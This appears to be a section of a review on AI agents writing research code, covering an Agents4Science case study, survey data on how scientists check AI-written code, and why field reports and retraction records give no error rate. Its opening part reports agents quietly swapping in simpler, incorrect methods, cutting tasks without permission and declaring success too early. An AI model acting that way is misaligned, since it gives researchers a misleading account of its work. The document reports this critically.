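The team tried four ideas in machine learning, and three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper that was accepted as a borderline case at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with an AI as the main author. This idea was the simplest to carry out because it only involved analysing existing models' answers and needed no training. The team rated the work as 95% autonomous, since people still chose the ideas, adjusted the prompts and toned down exaggerated claims.

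When something broke, the agents tended to simplify the task instead of fixing the cause. After training runs timed out, for instance, they replaced a planner that was supposed to search a tree of possible actions with a basic standard method. In another project, one mistake in a baseline led them to abandon the main idea. They also reported success too early. In one case they treated an average error of exactly zero as confirmation of the hypothesis, when it was a sign that the experiment had broken. Over long tasks they lost track of earlier decisions and ran baselines with settings that differed from the plan.

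One success in four attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 81%, and the team observed these failures without counting them. The success rate is also out of date, because much stronger models have followed. But the tendency to simplify has persisted. The svb developer repeatedly had to stop a newer agent from substituting simpler, incorrect methods, and agents in the follow-up paper benchmark also cut tasks down without permission.

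### How researchers check AI-written code

The teams in OpenAI's report put much of their effort into checking, but most researchers probably check far less. In the survey accounts that O'Brien and colleagues analysed, 7.5% of researchers compared the output with a known result, 1.2% did a calculation by hand and 2% asked another person, so at most about 11% did any of these. These checks matter most because they use evidence from outside the researcher's exchange with the AI.

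Researchers adapted their checks to the task. Of 88 people who used AI for debugging, 31 reported running the code as their only check, compared with 7 of 59 who used it for mathematical or scientific computing. Beginners trusted the tool more than themselves and more experienced programmers did the opposite, but the two groups did not report different checks.

The accounts come from a larger survey of 868 scientists, nearly all in the United States, in the summer of 2025. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) found that 191 of them were familiar with none of four standard practices: version control, testing, code review and continuous integration (building and testing software automatically after each change). People who accepted more lines of AI-written code at once also tended to feel more productive (correlation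 0.31). The survey did not measure whether the code was correct, and the experiments on fluent explanations suggest that confidence is a poor guide to correctness.

Most respondents used ChatGPT, and only 1.4% of the usable accounts named Claude Code as the main tool. Agents now write much more code at a time and can run their own tests, so checking habits may have changed a lot since then. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) argues that, in the physical sciences, the time-consuming part is shifting from writing code to verifying it. It proposes a six-step scale for rating how far a reader can trust an AI-assisted numerical experiment.

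### Why field reports give no error rate

Reports from use cover what benchmarks leave out, such as large files, old software with undocumented behaviour and the checks people make in practice. An established program is also a useful reference because many users have tested it, but it can still be wrong. The HelixForge team found several faults in the trusted tool it set out to replace.

Calculating an error rate requires the number of attempts and the number of errors, and field reports give neither. Suppose 100 teams try a project and 30 succeed. If 20% of the successes and 1% of the failures lead to a published account, readers will see on average six successes and 0.7 failures, an apparent success rate of about 90% instead of 30%. The MHCflurry developers describe an attempt from early 2025 that they abandoned after porting one component in a week, and Ewels mentions failed attempts from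 the same year. Both accounts were published because a later attempt succeeded.

The number of errors is just as uncertain, since a team can count only the errors it finds. If the bayesm team had stopped checking at the correlation of 0.991, it would have reported a success.

### Corrections and retractions

As of December 2026, it appears that no published correction or retraction has been publicly traced to faulty analysis code written by AI. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a correction to a well-known result in automated materials discovery, but they do not attribute the problem to AI-written code. The correction withdrew claims that the compounds were new to science and removed one compound that had leaked from the training data. The 936-agent experiment also included a withdrawal, but it took place in a journal that the agents ran themselves.

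The absence of documented cases is weak evidence that the code is reliable. For a case to be documented, someone has to notice that a published result is wrong, usually by rerunning the analysis or getting a conflicting result. They have to trace the error to the code, and the authors have to know and disclose that an AI wrote that part. A researcher who finds the error before publication will probably just fix it. Corrections also take time, and agents have only recently been able to handle projects of this size.

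Errors in human-written code have also gone unnoticed at first. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which chemists describing new compounds found a fault in scripts that others used to calculate chemical shifts, which help identify molecules. Retraction Watch's *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on ‘atmospheric thirst’ for calculation errors* reports a more recent case, with no known link to AI, in which the mistakes were found only after the paper had passed peer review.

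Even after a retraction, an AI coding error would be hard to find in existing records. Sokolov's *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026* reports that 23.6% of retractions in 2025 carried a tag for computer-aided or computer-generated content. The tag does not show whether a program computed the wrong number. To count such cases, journals would have to record both the faulty calculation and whether an AI wrote the code for it.
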